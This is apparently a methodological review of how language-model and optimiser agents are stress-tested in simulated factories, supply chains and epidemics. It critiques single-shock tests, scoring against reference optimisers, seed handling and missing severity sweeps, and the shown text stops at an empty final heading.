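A test that applies one shock at a time can't reproduce a crisis like the propofol shortage, because two shocks together may do much more or much less harm than the sum of their separate effects. *Factory-simulator* (Wodecki, Godlewski and Chojna, 2026) describes a simulated electronics factory that includes two scenarios with combined shocks, but none of its four language-model runs used either scenario. *CASCADE* (Bi, 2026) describes a method for replanning production and supply after a disruption. Its agents are optimisation programs, and its supply chain tests disrupt only one supplier at a time.

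### How Factory-simulator builds a world

The factory makes industrial controllers, smart monitors and sensor gateways from six components and nine materials. It has four suppliers, four customers, four production lines and two warehouses. A standard run lasts 52 periods, and the factory usually starts with no cash, a credit limit of 80,000 and enough materials for about three periods. In each period, the agent decides what to ship, repair, produce and buy. Wodecki and colleagues invented the parameters and did not calibrate them to a real company.

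A world has three inputs. The manifest describes the factory and the probability distributions of its parameters, and the scenario sets the starting conditions and disturbances. The seed fixes the random draws, all of which the simulator makes before the run begins.

A tester can also return to any period of a finished run, change a decision and continue in the same world. In a five-period example, postponing the assembly of four monitors by one period reduced final cash by 208 but profit by only 8. The other 200 was a customer's payment that would now arrive after the run ended.

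### Two shocks at once

In the regional crisis scenario, the factory loses any Asian delivery that arrives in periods 16 to 41, and first deliveries due in those periods come 16 periods late. One would expect the two shocks together to be worse than either alone, but for some deliveries they aren't. If the simulator applies the loss to the delayed arrival date, as the scenario's wording suggests, Asian deliveries fare like this:

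| Original due date | Loss alone | Delay alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period 20 | Lost | Arrives in period 36 | Lost |
| Period 30 | Lost | Arrives in period 46 | Arrives in period 46 |
| Period 40 | Lost | Arrives after the run ends | Arrives after the run ends |

The delivery due in period 30 is not lost in the combined crisis because the delay moves its arrival past the end of the loss window. Adding up the damage from two separate tests would count it as both lost and late.

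The combination also makes an overdue shipment harder to interpret. Gemini did well in one InventoryBench case by concluding that overdue shipments were lost and ordering more. In the regional crisis, the delivery due in period 20 is lost but the one due in period 30 is only late, so an agent that replaced both would later receive goods it no longer needed.

In the other combined scenario, demand for smart monitors rises to eight times its normal level in periods 14 to 41. In period 16, the line that mounts components on circuit boards breaks down completely and needs repair. Together, these disruptions may well do more harm than the sum of what each would do alone. Suppose a line can make 100 boards a week and customers want 60. If demand doubles to 120, the factory is 20 boards short each week. If a breakdown halves capacity to 50, it is 10 short. If both happen, it is 70 short, more than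 twice the 30 we get by adding the separate shortfalls.

Shocks can also interact when the responses to them draw on the same funds. An agent with no cash and a credit limit of 80,000 might get through a surge by borrowing 50,000 for materials, or through a supplier outage by borrowing 50,000 for more expensive substitutes, but it can't borrow enough to do both.

The interaction between shocks A and B is

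interaction = loss(A and B) − loss(A) − loss(B)

where each loss is the shortfall compared with an undisturbed world that has the same seed. In the example with the circuit boards, it is 70 − 20 − 10 = 40. It is negative when the shocks overlap, as when a chip shortage has already stopped a line that then breaks down.

To measure how the two shocks interact for an agent, a tester needs runs with neither shock, with each one alone and with both (a factorial design). The catalogue has a scenario with the same demand surge alone, but none with the same breakdown alone. Its other line scenarios break the final assembly line, remove the board line's working hours from period 18 or spoil most of the board line's output. A tester would have to write the missing scenario, which the software allows.

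### Scoring against an optimiser

The basic measure of success is profit over the whole run:

π = C_h − C_0 + R_h + V_h

C_0 and C_h are the cash at the start and end, R_h is what customers still owe, and V_h is the salvage value of the remaining stock. Wodecki and colleagues also convert profit into a score:

s = (π − π_0)/(π_r − π_0)

where π_0 is the profit from making no decisions at all and π_r is the profit of a reference optimiser that knows every future order and disruption. Doing nothing scores 0 and matching the reference scores 1. The reference repeatedly solves a mathematical program for the rest of the run, then uses approximate methods to turn the solution into whole actions. It isn't guaranteed to find the best possible plan, so a score can exceed 1.

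A low score may reflect missing information as well as poor decisions. In a ten-period example, the factory could not buy chips in periods 3 to 6. Three planners that learned of this only in period 3 each delivered 24 of 40 monitors on time and earned 919. The reference delivered all 40 and earned 1,766. When the planners were told in period 1, one of them matched the reference. Another also delivered all 40 but earned 1,732, mainly because it bought more material than it needed. The third, called the rolling planner, delivered 28 even with the early warning.

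Wodecki and colleagues therefore judge a language model's financial performance mainly by comparing its profit with that of the rolling planner, which receives the same disclosed information and plans a limited number of periods ahead.

### Four runs with a language model

The language model was OpenAI's gpt-6.1-terra, set to low reasoning effort. It filled three roles in turn. The planner proposed actions, the procurement role reviewed the purchases, and the reviewer corrected the plan after the simulator checked its feasibility. All four runs used seed 7. One was a three-period trial in a small factory. The other three lasted 52 periods, one in a steady market and two in a scenario where chip supplies failed in periods 10 to 41 and the agent received a warning in period 6.

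| Controller | World | Profit | Score | Ordered units shipped on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Steady market | 552,071 | 0.70 | 22% |
| Rolling planner | Steady market | 868,970 | 0.87 | 66% |
| Language model, run 1 | Chip outage | 203,627 | 0.57 | 18% |
| Language model, run 2 | Chip outage | −7,945 | 0.44 | 15% |
| Rolling planner | Chip outage | 179,459 | 0.55 | 37% |
| Reference with full foresight | Chip outage | 892,274 | 1.00 | 83% |

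The two outage runs had the same world, model and settings, yet their profits differed by 211,571. The language model beat the rolling planner in run 1 and lost heavily to it in run 2, so a study with only one run would have reported either a win or a heavy defeat. With two values, a 95% interval for the model's average profit extends about 1.3 million on either side of the mean. This interval is wider than the range between the profit from doing nothing and the profit with full foresight.

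Run 2 scored 0.44 although it lost money, because doing nothing would have lost 709,331. In run 1, the model shipped more of the ordered units than the rolling planner did (55% against 45%) and earned more, but it shipped only half as many on time. Testers could therefore disagree about whether the agent had failed, depending on whether they defined the breaking point by profit or by on-time shipping.

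During the outage, the model submitted empty plans in five periods of run 1 and six of run 2. Wodecki and colleagues don't count these as mistakes, and an agent with few chips and little credit may have had little to do.

Earlier versions of the agent sometimes failed to finish. In the first series, the long runs stopped after 11, 3 and 7 periods because the final plans broke the factory's rules, and the researchers then allowed up to two extra revisions per period. Allowing more revisions is sensible if the runs are meant to show that the software works, as the researchers present them, but a stress test would count those stops as failures.

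The long runs cost about $4 each in model fees. Running each of the two combined scenarios thirty times would cost roughly $240, so expense is a poor reason to leave them untested.

### What the 3,948 runs checked

The software's documentation also reports a much larger campaign, in which optimisers rather than language models made the decisions. It covered 23 scenarios (the steady market and 22 disturbed ones) plus three control settings, each with seeds 0 to 19, which makes 520 worlds. The developers ran several controllers in each world and repeated some runs, for a total of 3,948 runs.

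The campaign tested the simulator itself. In every run, the accounts balanced and no materials appeared or vanished without explanation. This is useful evidence because an accounting error could make a bad agent look profitable, but it doesn't show how a language model would perform in the same worlds.

The developers also checked whether each scenario had the expected effect by comparing a chosen outcome with the steady market for the same controller and seed. Six scenarios failed because at least one pairing showed a tie or a change in the wrong direction. A scenario can fail this check without being broken. When microchip prices quadruple, for example, a controller may buy fewer chips or switch recipes, so its total spending may not rise. Neither combined scenario is among the six, but passing would show only that the combined shock differs from a steady market as expected, not how it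 compares with the single shocks.

In four worlds, the reference optimiser found no solution within its limits, so the formula had no value for π_r and those worlds could not be scored. An agent could still have run the factory in them, and a tester could have compared the agent's profit directly with the rolling planner's.

Four worlds out of 520 is less than 1%, but the documentation summary doesn't identify them. If all four came from the same scenario, they would be a fifth of its twenty seeds. They may also be unusually difficult, in which case dropping them would inflate any agent's average.

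### How CASCADE's agents replan

Bi tests CASCADE's supply chain agents on a car-cockpit production network of 117 firms, from raw-material suppliers to customers, and 413 transport links. Each firm or link can act as an agent. An agent stores what it can make, its current commitments and its attitude to risk, and makes decisions by solving an optimisation problem. Bi notes that a language model could make these decisions instead, but he did not test one.

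When a supplier fails, contacting every firm takes time, while contacting only the nearest ones may not solve the problem. CASCADE starts small and widens the search if necessary:

1. A plant that has lost its supply sends a request to a few agents. The system chooses them by their ability to make the part, their closeness in the network and the similarity of their role.
2. Those agents calculate what they could supply and reply with offers.
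3. The plant drafts a new plan from the offers. The system checks that the plan meets the need, stays close enough to the old plan and keeps risk within a limit.
4. If the draft fails a check, the plant contacts more agents. If it passes, the plant confirms the orders.
5. A chosen supplier that now needs extra materials becomes a buyer and begins the same process.

Bi compares CASCADE with a central planner that collects information from everyone. In the manufacturing tests, CASCADE replanned much faster and used fewer messages. In the supply chain tests, the rules for counting messages favour CASCADE, because the central planner's total includes a request to every firm and a reply from each. With 117 firms, the planner has used 235 messages before it changes any orders. Bi acknowledges that he didn't test a version that always contacts a fixed number of neighbours, so it is unclear how much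 the step-by-step widening contributes.

The manufacturing tests come closest to combined shocks, since any of 20 machines can break down during a run. Choosing schedules that avoided fragile machines and likely delays reduced damaged products from an average of 7.0 to 3.8 over five trials. But Bi doesn't separate overlapping breakdowns from isolated ones or raise the breakdown rate step by step. (Some of the figures also need explaining. The average risk is higher than the peak risk, for instance.)

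### Longer lead times and the price of being late

In another experiment, Bi increased one supplier's lead time by 20%, 60% or 100%. The supplier makes instrument clusters for three cockpit plants, which can also buy from three other suppliers. Risk-neutral agents chose the plan with the best expected result, while risk-averse agents planned for the worst case.

| Increase in lead time | Attitude | Cost | Lateness |
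|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Neutral | 28,386 | 1 |
| 20% | Averse | 28,416 | 1 |
| 60% | Neutral | 28,386 | 6 |
| 60% | Averse | 29,342 | 5 |
| 100% | Neutral | 28,792 | 8 |
| 100% | Averse | 29,208 | 3 |

At 100%, caution cuts lateness from 8 to 3 for an extra cost of 416, mainly by moving orders to the backup suppliers. Testing only at 20% would have suggested that caution costs slightly more and has no benefit.

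Bi reports this last result as a 60% improvement in the overall objective. That figure depends on his penalty of 100,000 for each unit of lateness, which makes cost almost irrelevant. With a penalty of 1,000, the improvement would be about 12%. The direction of the result is much more secure than its size, because the cautious plan remains better for any penalty above about 83.

The table describes the plans as calculated in advance. Bi also simulated each setting 300 times with random lead times to count late products, but these runs only varied deliveries around a single known disruption. *Heterogeneous Risk Management Using a Multi-agent Framework for Supply Chain Disruption Response* (Bi, Estrada-Garcia and colleagues, 2025) assumes that agents detect the disruption immediately and know the probability distributions of production and lead times. A language-model agent in a real crisis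 would probably have neither advantage, especially if a second disruption hid the first.

### The eleven scenarios left out

Bi's other supply chain experiment removes one supplier in each scenario. There are 84 scenarios, one for each supplier that had work in the original plan. The remaining firms can exceed their normal production and transport capacity by up to 30%, at 50% extra cost per unit. Both the central planner and CASCADE found a plan that met all demand in 73 scenarios, and Bi restricts part of the analysis to those.

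For comparing the two methods' costs, it is reasonable to use only the cases where both met demand, because the cost measure counts only production and transport above normal capacity. A method that left 100 cockpits unbuilt would add no extra cost for them and could look cheaper than one that built them all.

Because of the same restriction, the 73 scenarios can't be used to estimate how often the network recovers, since they were included only if it did. All the failures are in the other eleven scenarios, 13% of the total. Bi explains that a supplier may have no substitute, or that the substitutes may have too little spare capacity. He doesn't say in how many of the eleven both methods failed and in how many only one did. If the central planner had solved all eleven, the filter would have removed every case in which CASCADE's limited communication led to failure. If neither method could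 solve them, they show a limit of the network.

A tester who claims an agent is robust should include all 84 scenarios in the denominator and separately report those in which no plan can meet demand. In those scenarios, the tester can still compare the agent's shortage with the smallest possible shortage.

(It is also uncertain whether Bi applied the filter throughout. He groups the scenarios by the structure of the network and says the groups cover the 73 feasible cases, but their sizes are 53, 16, 2 and 13, which add up to 84.)

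### Losing two suppliers

Each of the 84 scenarios involves the loss of only one agent, so even a perfect record on them would not show what happens when two suppliers fail together. *A Distributed Approach for Agile Supply Chain Decision-Making Based on Network Attributes* (2025), an earlier study of the same kind of agents, has the same limit. It defines a supplier's redundancy as the number of other agents that can do its job. Losing one supplier may be harmless because another can take over its work, but if both fail, there may be no agent left to do it.

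Suppose three suppliers make the same part. Each has a normal capacity of 100 and currently makes 70, so together they meet the plants' total need of 210. Under Bi's rule, each can raise its output to 130.

| Suppliers lost | Maximum output | Shortage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 390 | 0 |
| Any one | 260 | 0 |
| Any two | 130 | 80 |

The plants recover fully, without a shortage, in all three tests where they lose one supplier, but losing two leaves them 38% short. The 73 recoverable scenarios alone form 2,628 possible pairs, and the single-supplier results can't show which of those pairs would cause a shortage.

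## A city mayor agent in two simulated epidemics

The factory and supplier studies describe many kinds of disruption but tested a language model in few or none of them. By contrast, Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan tested their mayor agent in 80 simulated years, but the disease was equally contagious in every one. They varied only how the public responded to the epidemic and what help the mayor got.

### Two worlds and four versions of the mayor

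Every run starts with one infectious person and uses the SEIR settings given earlier, which make R0 equal to 2. Each day the simulator sets the transmission rate to

β = 0.2 × b × (1 − 0.8G) × ε

where G is the mayor's restriction level, b is the effect of the public's own caution and ε is a random number between 0.5 and 1.5.

In World 1, b is always 1, so people take no precautions unless the mayor orders them. In World 2,

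b = 1/(1 + 0.0005C)

where C is the recent number of reported cases per day. At 2,000 cases a day, b is one half. That is enough to stop a disease with an R0 of 2 from growing even if the mayor leaves everything open, so World 2 is the easier of the two.

The base version of the mayor uses one answer from GPT-5 nano each week. A second version adds a paragraph about feedback loops to the prompt. A third, which Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan call an ensemble, asks the model the same question ten times and averages the restriction levels and forecasts. The fourth combines the added paragraph with the ensemble. Each version ran ten times in each world. In each run, the mayor made no decisions for the first five weeks, then made 48 weekly decisions.

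### What the mayor reads

The prompt casts the model as Jennifer, a pragmatic elected mayor who should keep the city open by default and restrict business only when case numbers clearly justify it. It gives last week's cases and restriction level, and then the same two facts for five remembered weeks. The simulator draws the memories at random with weights

w_i ∝ exp(0.1(i − n))

where n is the number of stored weeks and i runs from 0 for the oldest to n − 1 for the newest. Each step back in time lowers the weight by about 10%, so a memory ten weeks older than the newest has 37% of its weight. Once the mayor has forty weeks to remember, the last ten hold about 64% of the total.

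The prompt also includes a comparison figure of 700 flu cases a week in an ordinary flu season. This may mislead the mayor because, by the paper's formula, the epidemic figure is a daily average, while the flu figure is a weekly total. When the city has 4,900 new infections a week, the mayor reads "700", which looks like ordinary flu. An unchecked epidemic with an R0 of 2 takes about a month to grow sevenfold, so an agent that waited for the two numbers to match would act about a month later than it meant to. All four versions share the flaw, so it shouldn't favour one over another, but it could explain some of the base mayor's slowness.

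### Averaging ten answers in World 1

In all four versions, the mayor tightened restrictions after cases rose and relaxed them after cases fell. The versions differed in how early and how firmly they acted. The table shows total cases over the year, with the base version set to 100 in each world.

| Version of the mayor | World 1 | World 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 100 | 100 |
| With the feedback paragraph | about 67 | about 67 |
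| Average of ten answers | about 133 | slightly above 100 |
| Average of ten answers, with the paragraph | about 50 | about 67 |

Averaging made things worse in World 1 without the paragraph, raising infections by about a third. With the paragraph, it improved on the single mayor's result by about a quarter, and the two changes together halved infections. A tester who had tried averaging with only one of the two prompts would have reached a confident and wrong general conclusion. (Majority voting in the Beer Game, by comparison, left the orders unstable.)

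Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan suggest that one poor answer out of ten, such as removing all restrictions, can distort the average. That seems unlikely to be the main reason. If nine answers are 0.6 and one is 0, the average is still 0.54, whereas a single mayor who answered 0 would reopen the whole city for a week.

The average of ten answers to a prompt has the same expected value as one answer, so averaging can't change the expected restriction in any one week. The difference has to build up through the later prompts, which contain the earlier decisions. Suppose nine answers keep the city open and one proposes a restriction of 0.5. The ensemble sets 0.05, and next week's prompt shows a city that is practically open. A single mayor would set 0.5 in one case out of ten, and would then see 0.5 as the current policy. If the model tends to keep a large restriction but drop a tiny one, the city will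 stay open for longer under the ensemble. This fits another explanation in the paper, that averaging amplifies policy inertia. A simple test would be to remove last week's restriction from the prompt and run both versions again.

### What the paragraph added

The World 1 paragraph explains that infections cause more infections, that the epidemic slows as people become immune, and that restrictions reduce transmission. It adds that people in this town ignore the disease unless the government acts, and that they will comply if it does. An agent given this paragraph might restrict earlier because it understands exponential growth better, or simply because it has read that restrictions work. A control prompt with one sentence telling the mayor to act early would help distinguish these explanations.

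The paragraph was also correct, because Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan wrote a different text for each world to match its equations. They acknowledge that real policymakers often receive conflicting or wrong advice. An easy follow-up test would be to give the mayor in World 2 the World 1 text, which would wrongly tell the mayor that people take no precautions of their own, and measure how much of the benefit remains.

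The mayor's forecast error fell too, but partly because there were fewer cases. The error is the sum of the absolute differences between forecast and actual cases, so it falls when there are fewer cases to forecast. If a mayor's forecasts are always 20% too low, halving the number of cases halves the error even though the forecasting is no better. Measuring the error as a percentage would avoid this.

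The study doesn't score the economic cost of restrictions, although the prompt asks the mayor to weigh it. Judged only by cases, a constant restriction would do extremely well. Setting the restriction to 0.65 in week 6 and keeping it there lowers the average number of people each case infects to 0.96. In World 1, the city would then have at most a few hundred infections in the year, against roughly 800,000 with no restrictions. Most cities would reject a year of 65% closure, but a score based only on cases leaves out their reasons. Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan wanted to model human-like decisions, not to find the best policy, so they had less need for a reference policy to compare the agent against. Anyone citing the study as evidence that the agent governs well would need that comparison.

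### Results in World 2

Every version had far fewer cases in World 2 than in World 1, because people became cautious when the mayor was slow to act. This also left less for the mayor to improve. The average restriction effect was nearly the same in all four versions, unlike in World 1, and averaging ten answers without the paragraph raised cases only modestly. The paragraph cut cases by about a third whether the mayor used one answer or ten. The ensemble with the paragraph made the most accurate forecasts, followed by the single mayor with the paragraph.

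Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan conclude that an informed mayor can reduce cases by responding faster, without necessarily imposing more restrictions overall. This is compatible with their regression of the weekly decisions, in which the paragraph raised the restriction by about 3 percentage points, given the same recent cases, previous restriction and memories. A mayor who restricts a little more at a given level of cases can end the year with a similar average restriction, because there are fewer cases to respond to.

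World 2 is difficult in its own way because the public becomes less cautious as cases fall. If the mayor lifts restrictions then, public caution and official restrictions both stop slowing the spread at about the same time.

### A mayor who gets used to high case numbers

The same regressions show a weakness that isn't visible in the average results. In World 1, an extra 1,000 cases a day last week was associated with a restriction about 7 percentage points higher, but the same increase across the remembered weeks was associated with one about 8 points lower. In World 2, the restriction was about 14 points higher and 16 points lower, respectively. Because the two effects nearly cancel out, the mayor mostly responds to cases that are high compared with what it remembers, and it may restrict no more after months of high case numbers than after months of low ones.

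Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan say this may be a sign of normalization. Normalization could be dangerous in a long epidemic that stays at a high level, but their runs used only one R0 value and may never have produced such an epidemic.

The previous week's restriction was the strongest predictor of the current week's. In the simplest World 1 regression, a restriction 0.10 higher one week predicted one about 0.08 higher the next. The same regression implies an average restriction of roughly 0.25 over the 48 decisions, far below the 0.625 needed to stop early growth. That average includes quiet weeks, so it doesn't show how strict the mayor was at the peak. But because restrictions were so low on average and nobody in the city takes precautions voluntarily, growing immunity probably ended many of the outbreaks.

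### Do the ten runs share one seed?

The main text describes ten independent runs "with the same random seeds", and the appendix gives the seed as 42. But the paper presents the range across runs as a measure of randomness in both the epidemic and the model. Whether the range can measure both depends on when the program sets the seed.

If the program resets the seed to 42 before every run, all ten runs have the same daily noise, and the range reflects only the model's randomness. If the program sets the seed once and then carries out all ten runs, each run gets different noise, and the range reflects both the noise and the model's randomness. According to the appendix, the model's randomness contributes to variation "even with identical seeds", which is compatible with either procedure.

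The noise in the simulated epidemics is mild. The daily factor ε has a standard deviation of 0.29, but highs and lows largely cancel out over several weeks. By the time the mayor starts making decisions, the noise has typically moved the number of infections up or down by about a fifth, which is about three days' growth at R0 = 2. Ten different environment seeds would therefore give the mayor ten rather similar epidemics.

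Each range runs from the lowest to the highest of ten results. An eleventh run would have about an 18% chance of falling outside it, so the ranges are a poor guide to tail outcomes.

### What a severity sweep would test

Changing the public's behaviour does test whether an agent can cope with a different system. But both worlds have the same disease, and the public's added caution only makes that disease easier to control. A severity sweep would raise β, and with it R0 in proportion, while keeping each version of the mayor and each world otherwise fixed.

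In World 1, the restriction needed to stop early growth is

G = (1 − 1/R0)/0.8

This gives the earlier thresholds of 0.625 at R0 = 2 and about 0.94 at R0 = 4. At R0 = 2, any closure level above 0.625 succeeds, so the mayor has a wide margin for error. The prompt doesn't include R0, so at R0 = 4 the mayor would have to work out from rising case numbers that the disease requires a nearly complete closure, despite an instruction to keep the city open by default.

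Above R0 = 5, no restriction level is enough to stop early growth, but the mayor's decisions still affect how many people are infected. At R0 = 6, for example, a permanent closure would reduce the average number of people each case infects to 1.2, and about 31% of the city would eventually catch the disease instead of nearly everyone. In this range, a tester should therefore compare the mayor with the best available policy rather than record every run as a failure.

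World 2 has no such limit, because public caution grows with the number of cases. At R0 = 6, a complete closure plus the level of caution at 400 cases a day would stop growth. The agent's breaking point in World 2 would therefore depend on how many cases the tester will accept.

If the mayor starts in a fixed week, a faster disease also means a larger outbreak when it makes its first decision. At R0 = 2, the city has about one new case a day at that point, while at R0 = 5 it would have dozens. If the tester wants to measure only the response to a faster disease, the mayor should start at a fixed number of cases instead.

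Compute is a weak excuse for leaving this out. Testing five values of R0 with ten runs each would take 2,400 model calls for the single mayor in one world, less than half the roughly 5,200 that each ensemble configuration used.

### Severity and delay compound

The mayor in the study receives perfect case counts with no reporting delay. Real policymakers face delays from testing and then from their own administration, and the harm these delays cause depends heavily on R0.

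Early in an outbreak nearly everyone is susceptible and infections grow like exp(rt), where r is the daily growth rate. Substituting this into the SEIR equations gives

(1 + Lr)(1 + Dr) = R0

With L = 4 and D = 10, r is about 0.061 at R0 = 2 and 0.186 at R0 = 5. A two-week delay multiplies infections by exp(14r). The table's last column shows how long the mayor would then have to keep the city completely closed to undo that growth.

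| R0 | Restriction needed in World 1 | Growth during a two-week delay | Days of complete closure to reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.625 | 2.3 times | 17 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 4.6 times | 49 |
| 4 | 0.94 | 8.2 times | 141 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 13.6 times | Closure only holds infections level |
| 6 | No level is enough | 21.6 times | Infections keep growing |

(These figures treat time as continuous and ignore growing immunity. A simulator that updates its numbers once a day could give somewhat slower growth, especially at high R0.)

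The same two-week delay adds about two and a half weeks of city closure at R0 = 2 and more than four and a half months at R0 = 4. When the disease is more contagious, infections grow faster during the delay and fall more slowly under the strictest policy available. Testing a high R0 without a delay and, separately, a delay at R0 = 2 would miss most of this combined effect.

Old data would also make the danger harder to see. If the latest report is two weeks old and shows 100 cases a day, the current figure is about 230 at R0 = 2 and about 1,360 at R0 = 5. Of the mayor's habits, staying close to last week's decision would probably do the most damage here. If the agent closes only a fifth of the gap to the right restriction each week, as one reading of the regression suggests, it needs about three weeks to get halfway, on top of any delay in the data. The regression can't prove that the agent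 is this slow, because a slowly changing epidemic would also produce similar decisions from week to week. A sweep over R0 could show whether it is.

### Other wordings and other models

Aoki and Ghaffarzadegan report results for one model and one base prompt. They also tried GPT-4 in preliminary experiments and found its responses inconsistent. *Coordinated Pandemic Control with Large Language Model Agents as Policymaking Assistants* (2026) also uses language-model agents for pandemic policymaking, but most of the evidence on how prompt wording and model choice affect results comes from simulations in which language models play the public. Those results don't transfer directly to a mayor, because errors in many citizens' small decisions can partly cancel out, while one odd decision by a mayor affects everyone.

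Williams and Hosseinichimeh (2026) tested the smallest changes in wording, in *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents*. In their simulated town, ChatGPT decides each day whether each of 100 people stays at home. Replacing "knows about" the virus with "is aware of" made no significant difference, but replacing "knows" with "learns" reduced the share of people who went out by about 10 percentage points at the same level of new cases, perhaps because "learns" makes the virus sound new. Adding that people already had enough savings raised the share by about 9 points, although the researchers had expected it to fall. They ran the simulation only five times for each wording, and they warn that the results may apply only to the version of ChatGPT they used.

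Prompts that change the information as well as the wording can have larger effects. In *An Infectious Disease Spread Simulation Based on Large Language Model Decision Making* (Khaokaew, Xue and colleagues, 2026), four small open models decided whether residents of Atlanta and San Francisco would report flu symptoms. A simple question produced reporting rates near 90%, while a prompt that mentioned a family member's earlier decision produced 55% to 65%. The ranking of groups was more stable than the rates, as richer and better-educated residents reported more often under all five prompts. The choice of model explained only about 4% of the variation in predicted rates, compared with 20% for income, but the models' median rates in one comparison still ranged from about 40% to 65%. If a mayor agent relied on reports from simulated residents like these, its case numbers would depend on the prompt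 given to the residents.

Differences between models are harder to measure when each model runs only once. *The Epi-LLM Framework* (Ferencz, Keeling and colleagues, 2026) used survey answers from players of an epidemic game at a university in Baghdad to give its agents different beliefs about health. Each agent decided every day whether to quarantine for a few points or go out for more. Llama 3 70B kept more agents in quarantine for longer and had the fewest infections of the four models, while Nemotron 120B had a higher peak. But each model had only one run, with one fixed seed, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate the effect of the model from chance.

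Chance might matter more for Nemotron's decisions than for Llama's. In a separate check, Ferencz and colleagues repeated the agents' decisions ten times under identical conditions and scored the agreement from 0.5 (random) to 1 (always the same). Llama scored close to 1 and Nemotron about 0.6. If the score is the share of repeats that gave the more common answer, as its range suggests, Nemotron's score is about what ten coin tosses would give on average (0.62). Ferencz and colleagues suggest that more variable models may represent real people better, but random answers are not the same as differences between people with different beliefs.

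Telling the agents that they lived in China, Iraq, Kenya or the United Kingdom made no significant difference between the four countries. All four epidemics did differ from the one without a country label, so adding a label mattered even though its content didn't. (The paper's text and the caption of its chart disagree about whether the unlabelled epidemic had the higher or the lower peak.)

*Epidemic Modeling with Generative Agents*, a Virginia Tech dissertation from August 2026, makes the broadest comparison, testing 21 configurations of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In most of them, a given personal characteristic changed an agent's likelihood of staying at home in the same direction, but the size of the effect differed several-fold. A model's size, version and release date did not predict its results, so a tester can't assume that a newer model from the same company will behave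 like the old one. The dissertation concludes that such simulations are better suited to claims about the direction of an effect than about its size. By that standard, the finding that the feedback paragraph helps the mayor is more likely to hold for another model than the figure of one third.

A difference in quantity can still decide whether an epidemic grows. *Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2026) used three models to estimate how French people changed their daily contacts during COVID-19. For the second national lockdown, the average ranged from 3.98 contacts a day with one model to 5.83 with another. If transmission is proportional to contacts and each case infects 0.8 others at the lower figure, each case infects about 1.17 others at the higher figure, and the simulated epidemic grows instead of shrinking.

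Mao and colleagues could correct for this because they had records of real hospital admissions. They multiplied each model's contacts by a factor that made the simulated epidemic fit those records. The median factor was 1.13 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1.59 for GPT-4o mini. After this correction, all three models reproduced the timing and overall size of the French waves. A tester who replaced the public in World 2 with language-model citizens, and then raised R0 beyond anything on record, could not make the same correction because there would be no admissions records to fit.

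## An epidemic policy agent moved to new regions and new waves

In *EpiWorld*, Memon, Su and colleagues (2026) trained their epidemic simulator on hospital records. Their language-model agent recommends public-health measures for US states, and they tested it on states and a COVID-19 wave that the simulator had not seen in training. Outcomes got worse when they reused the agent's stored lessons from one wave in another. Few studies of decision agents include a test that could detect this kind of harm.

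### Proposals, predictions and lessons

EpiWorld's simulator is a world model, a program that learns from data how a system changes after an action. It predicts the next week's cases, hospitalisations and deaths from three weeks of figures for each state, the links between states, and the proposed measures. The language model then proposes new measures, and the two alternate for eight weeks.

The language model has three kinds of help. Fixed rules based on public-health guidance identify the phase of the epidemic and limit how strict the measures may be. Statistical tools estimate quantities such as the current reproduction number and the severity of the disease. Stored lessons adjust the tools' settings. A separate analyser writes these lessons after reviewing batches of simulated outcomes for groups of states whose responses differed from the tools' assumptions. One lesson, drawn from California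 and New York, is that dense and socially vulnerable populations respond to moderate restrictions the way others respond to light ones, so the agent should choose measures one level stricter.

In 2,640 decisions on real US data, 41% of proposals fell outside the limits. Most of these kept masks and testing in place while a wave was declining, but 2% of all proposals broke the limits in ways that Memon and colleagues considered unsafe and would refer to a human. It is unclear whether the reported reductions in hospitalisation include proposals outside the limits.

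### Three datasets and three held-out tests

| Dataset | What it contains | What training left out | Choices open to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real US COVID-19 | Weekly records from 50 states and Washington, DC, December 2020 to February 2022 | Time: everything after September 2021, including the Omicron wave | 13 kinds of measure with 3 to 5 levels each |
| Simulated COVID-19 | An SEIR model with travel between states, 183 days per run | State: ten states | Five levels, from no measures to full lockdown |
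| Simulated influenza | An SEIR model with seasons, vaccination and fading immunity, 240 days per run | State: ten states. Intervention: some levels of public advice and vaccination | Four levels of public advice and four of vaccination |

Only the Omicron test changes the disease, and it changes several traits at once, since Omicron spread faster than earlier variants, escaped more immunity and caused milder illness. The ten held-out states have the same disease and the same range of policies as the training states, so success there shows that the system works in new places, not that it can handle a more severe epidemic. Memon and colleagues give one held-out forecasting score for influenza, which doesn't show how much the unfamiliar interventions worsened the forecasts.

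### The headline reductions

The table gives the reduction in total hospitalisations over eight weeks compared with the historical policy. EpiPolicy-RL and EpidRLearn use reinforcement learning, and ADIOS evolves policies by trial and selection. Memon and colleagues retrained all three inside EpiWorld's world model. The fixed skills are the rules and tools without lessons.

| Method | Real US Omicron | Simulated COVID-19 | Simulated influenza |
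|---|---|---|---|
| EpiPolicy-RL | 22.2% | 8.2% | 12.4% |
| ADIOS | 33.4% | 12.5% | 18.6% |
| EpidRLearn | 37.5% | 13.9% | 20.9% |
| Base language model | 46.0% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| With fixed skills | 48.0% | 17.8% | 26.7% |
| With lessons | 59.3% | 22.0% | 33.0% |

Memon and colleagues describe the Omicron result as a further reduction of about 58% compared with EpidRLearn. This means that the agent's reduction in hospitalisations (59.3%) was 58% larger than EpidRLearn's (37.5%). Hospitalisations were about 35% lower with the agent than with EpidRLearn, at 40.7% of the historical total compared with 62.5%.

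The three columns are also almost exactly proportional. Multiplying the Omicron figures by 0.371 gives the simulated COVID-19 column, and multiplying by 0.5565 gives the influenza column. Only one of the twelve results is off, by 0.1 points. Experiments with different diseases, measures and simulators would hardly ever produce this by chance, and Memon and colleagues describe no common rescaling that would explain it. Until someone does, counting the columns as three independent confirmations would be a mistake.

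The 59.3% probably also overstates how well the agent could have done at the start of the Omicron wave. The wave was new to the world model, but the lessons apparently came from simulated Omicron outcomes. An agent deployed when the wave began would have had no such lessons, so the 48.0% without lessons is a fairer estimate for a new wave.

### Rerunning the policies in a second simulator

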